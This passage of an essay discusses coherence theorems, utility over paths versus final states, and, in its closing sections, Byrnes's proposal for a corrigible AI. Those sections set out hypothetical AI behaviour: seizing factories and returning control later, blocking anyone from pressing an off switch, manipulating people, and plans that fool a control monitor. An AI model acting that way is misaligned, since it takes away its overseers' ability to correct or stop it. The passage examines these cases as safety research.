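The traveller is an example of what the theorem excludes. Suppose we split the junction according to the city of departure but leave New York and Boston as single states. The traveller chooses New York from one junction state and Boston from the other, so both cities must have the same value and, by this test, the traveller has no preference that matters. If we also split the final cities, no final state can be reached from both junction states, and the inconsistency disappears.

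Wentworth and Lorell note that the result depends on giving no reward for earlier steps. If earlier steps can be rewarded, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. They compare this to electric fields. Suitable charges can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, coherence restricts an agent's behaviour while nothing it values directly is happening. They conclude that a system which plans for distant results must behave like a utility maximiser in a less trivial sense.

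The theorem leaves out uncertainty, and its proof fails if the agent can't observe the whole state. One commenter objected that it starts by assuming values for final states, while coherence theorems usually start with preferences and prove that a utility function exists. The theorem shows that a restricted utility function can describe an agent incorrectly, but it doesn't show that agents have utilities of this restricted kind.

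Ngo thinks people often care about sequences of states, not just single states. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. In any given year, there may be no reliable record of whether anyone read it in earlier years, so no single state of the world determines whether the writer succeeded. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

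Ngo adds that people who follow moral rules or try to be virtuous seem to care about what they do along the way, and that almost everyone does this to some extent. He therefore finds it more plausible to model humans as caring about world-trajectories (complete courses of events) than about world-states. He later lost confidence in the two formal definitions he used, but still stood by the broad argument.

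A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* imagined a final state that includes a logbook of every event, so that an agent could express its preferences over paths as preferences about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes replied that if the agent can alter the logbook, it has a reason to do so. If nobody can alter it, the logbook is only a way to give the agent preferences over paths. Ngo's musician would accept a record that nobody can alter, but not a forged one.

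### Ignoring differences that nobody cares about

We can allow preferences over paths but group together those that differ only in trivial ways. Suppose a robot twitches in a random sequence. If no designer or user would care which sequence it used, and natural selection wouldn't favour one over another, we put all paths that differ only in this respect in the same group. A utility function that treats each group as one outcome can't rank the robot's actual sequence above the others.

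Even if utility depends only on states, we need to group slightly different states together and treat them as the same. Ngo points out that the agent who returns to San Francisco is not in exactly the same state as before, since it is older, may be sunburned and remembers the trip. If every small difference can matter, no series of choices can show that the agent's preferences are cyclic, because it never faces the same choice twice. People normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think they have changed their mind, even though they now remember refusing the first offer.

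Utility can still depend on the path after we group paths together. For example, we can group the traveller's journeys by their first and last cities and ignore the seat, the weather and the exact time of arrival. If the traveller always chose New York after sitting by the window and Boston after sitting in the aisle, those choices would contradict every utility function over these groups that strictly ranks the two destinations.

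The weakness of this reply is that someone has to choose the groups. Ngo argues that if we choose them by what people find important, the conclusions depend mainly on that choice rather than on the axioms. He would rather ask whether an agent is goal-directed and admit that this is partly a matter of judgment. Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes, which Maurice had to satisfy, has the same weakness.

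### Preferring simple utility functions

A utility function can also fit behaviour without explaining it. Suppose a robot chooses between two twitches ten times and sees a red or green light after each one. A policy must specify what it does after every possible series of lights, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries. If the entries are random, the utility function from Shah's construction must also contain all 1,023 of them, so it adds no information to the table of actions. By contrast, the traveller's utility function needs only a short description.

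Shah expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, since such a function would have to be fairly simple. But simplicity doesn't guarantee a goal. An agent that follows the rule "Choose actions that begin with A" has no goal in the ordinary sense, even though the rule is short.

Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. The lengths of the shortest descriptions of a goal in two programming languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that program may be long. Commenters on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* disagreed about whether the choice of language leaves enough freedom to make strange goals look simple.

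### Asking what the agent would have done

Ngo notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single time, whereas an observer sees an agent follow only one path. The axioms are mostly about lotteries. Shah points out that in a world without chance they require little more than a transitive ranking of histories, and whatever the agent does, we can choose a ranking that puts the history that occurred at the top.

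Hypothetical choices provide a much stronger test. Suppose a traveller who starts in Washington values New York at 10, a night at the junction at 3 and Boston at 0. A coin toss between the junction and Boston is then worth 1.5. The traveller should prefer a 20 per cent chance of New York, with Boston otherwise, to the coin toss, because that chance is worth 2. They should prefer the coin toss to a 10 per cent chance of New York, which is worth only 1. Someone who makes the opposite choices doesn't have these utilities.

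We can run this kind of test on a computer program by saving a copy of its memory and offering each copy a different choice. The copies have the same past, so it can't explain any differences between their choices. With a person, we can only observe one choice or ask what they would choose.

The test still requires a limit on what counts as part of a path. If a utility function may depend on which lotteries were on offer, it can again fit every answer. But if we fix in advance how paths are described, hypothetical choices can refute a path utility without our assuming that the agent cares only about the end. The claim that path utilities are empty would then be harder to defend than after watching a single run.

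In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace agrees with Shah that if a concept of goal-directedness is consistent with any behaviour, it can't by itself imply danger from AI. But she argues that coherence still pushes agents toward pursuing goals, because an agent that already cares somewhat about results has a reason to remove habits that waste its resources. This doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which doesn't care about results.

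### An agent that accepts correction

Byrnes uses the difference between paths and final states to propose a corrigible AI, one that lets people switch it off or change its goals. It also doesn't disable its off switch, press the switch itself or persuade people to press it. He doubts that preferences purely about future states can produce this behaviour.

In his proposal, an AI that makes paperclips gives each plan two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the idea that there will be many paperclips, and the other how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The AI combines the scores and chooses the best plan. The word "remain" matters, because an AI could take control now and give it back later. Suppose the AI adds 50 to a plan's paperclip score if people have control:

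| Plan | Paperclip score | Total if only control at the end counts | Total if control throughout counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask permission at each step | 60 | 110 | 110 |
| Seize the factories and return them later | 90 | 140 | 90 |

The AI seizes the factories if only control at the end counts, but asks permission if control throughout counts. The result also depends on the weights. With a bonus of 20 instead of 50, asking permission would total 80 and the AI would seize the factories in either case.

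Preferences over paths don't generally make an AI accept correction. One commenter cited a finding by the researcher Alex Turner that preferences over paths can lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. Another pointed out that earlier papers on corrigibility had used utilities over histories. The proposal therefore depends on the particular concept of control, and Byrnes considers it an open question how an AI would learn that concept and apply it in unfamiliar situations.

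He is less worried that the AI would change itself to escape control, since a plan to do so would score badly on that criterion. It might still change itself in this way by accident. He also accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips would make more of them.

The commenter who cited Turner objected that control depends on what would happen if people tried to use the switch. Suppose an AI wants to be off if someone presses the switch and running otherwise. It can satisfy this preference by preventing anyone from pressing the switch. Byrnes answered that a path on which the AI manipulates people could receive a low score. The commenter replied that if the score depends on the AI's own reasoning, the AI has to evaluate paths that include the process of evaluating them. So the proposal may need a utility that depends on branches not taken, like the one Machina's mother needs.

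Another commenter doubted that the two scores would stay separate in practice, because the part of the AI that makes plans may look for ones that fool the part that recognises whether people are in control. Byrnes compared the AI to Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had saved it, because she judges that plan by what she now understands it would do. But he conceded that Sally and her colleague Ahmed might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving the rainforest. An AI and its designers could similarly disagree about what it means for people to remain in control.
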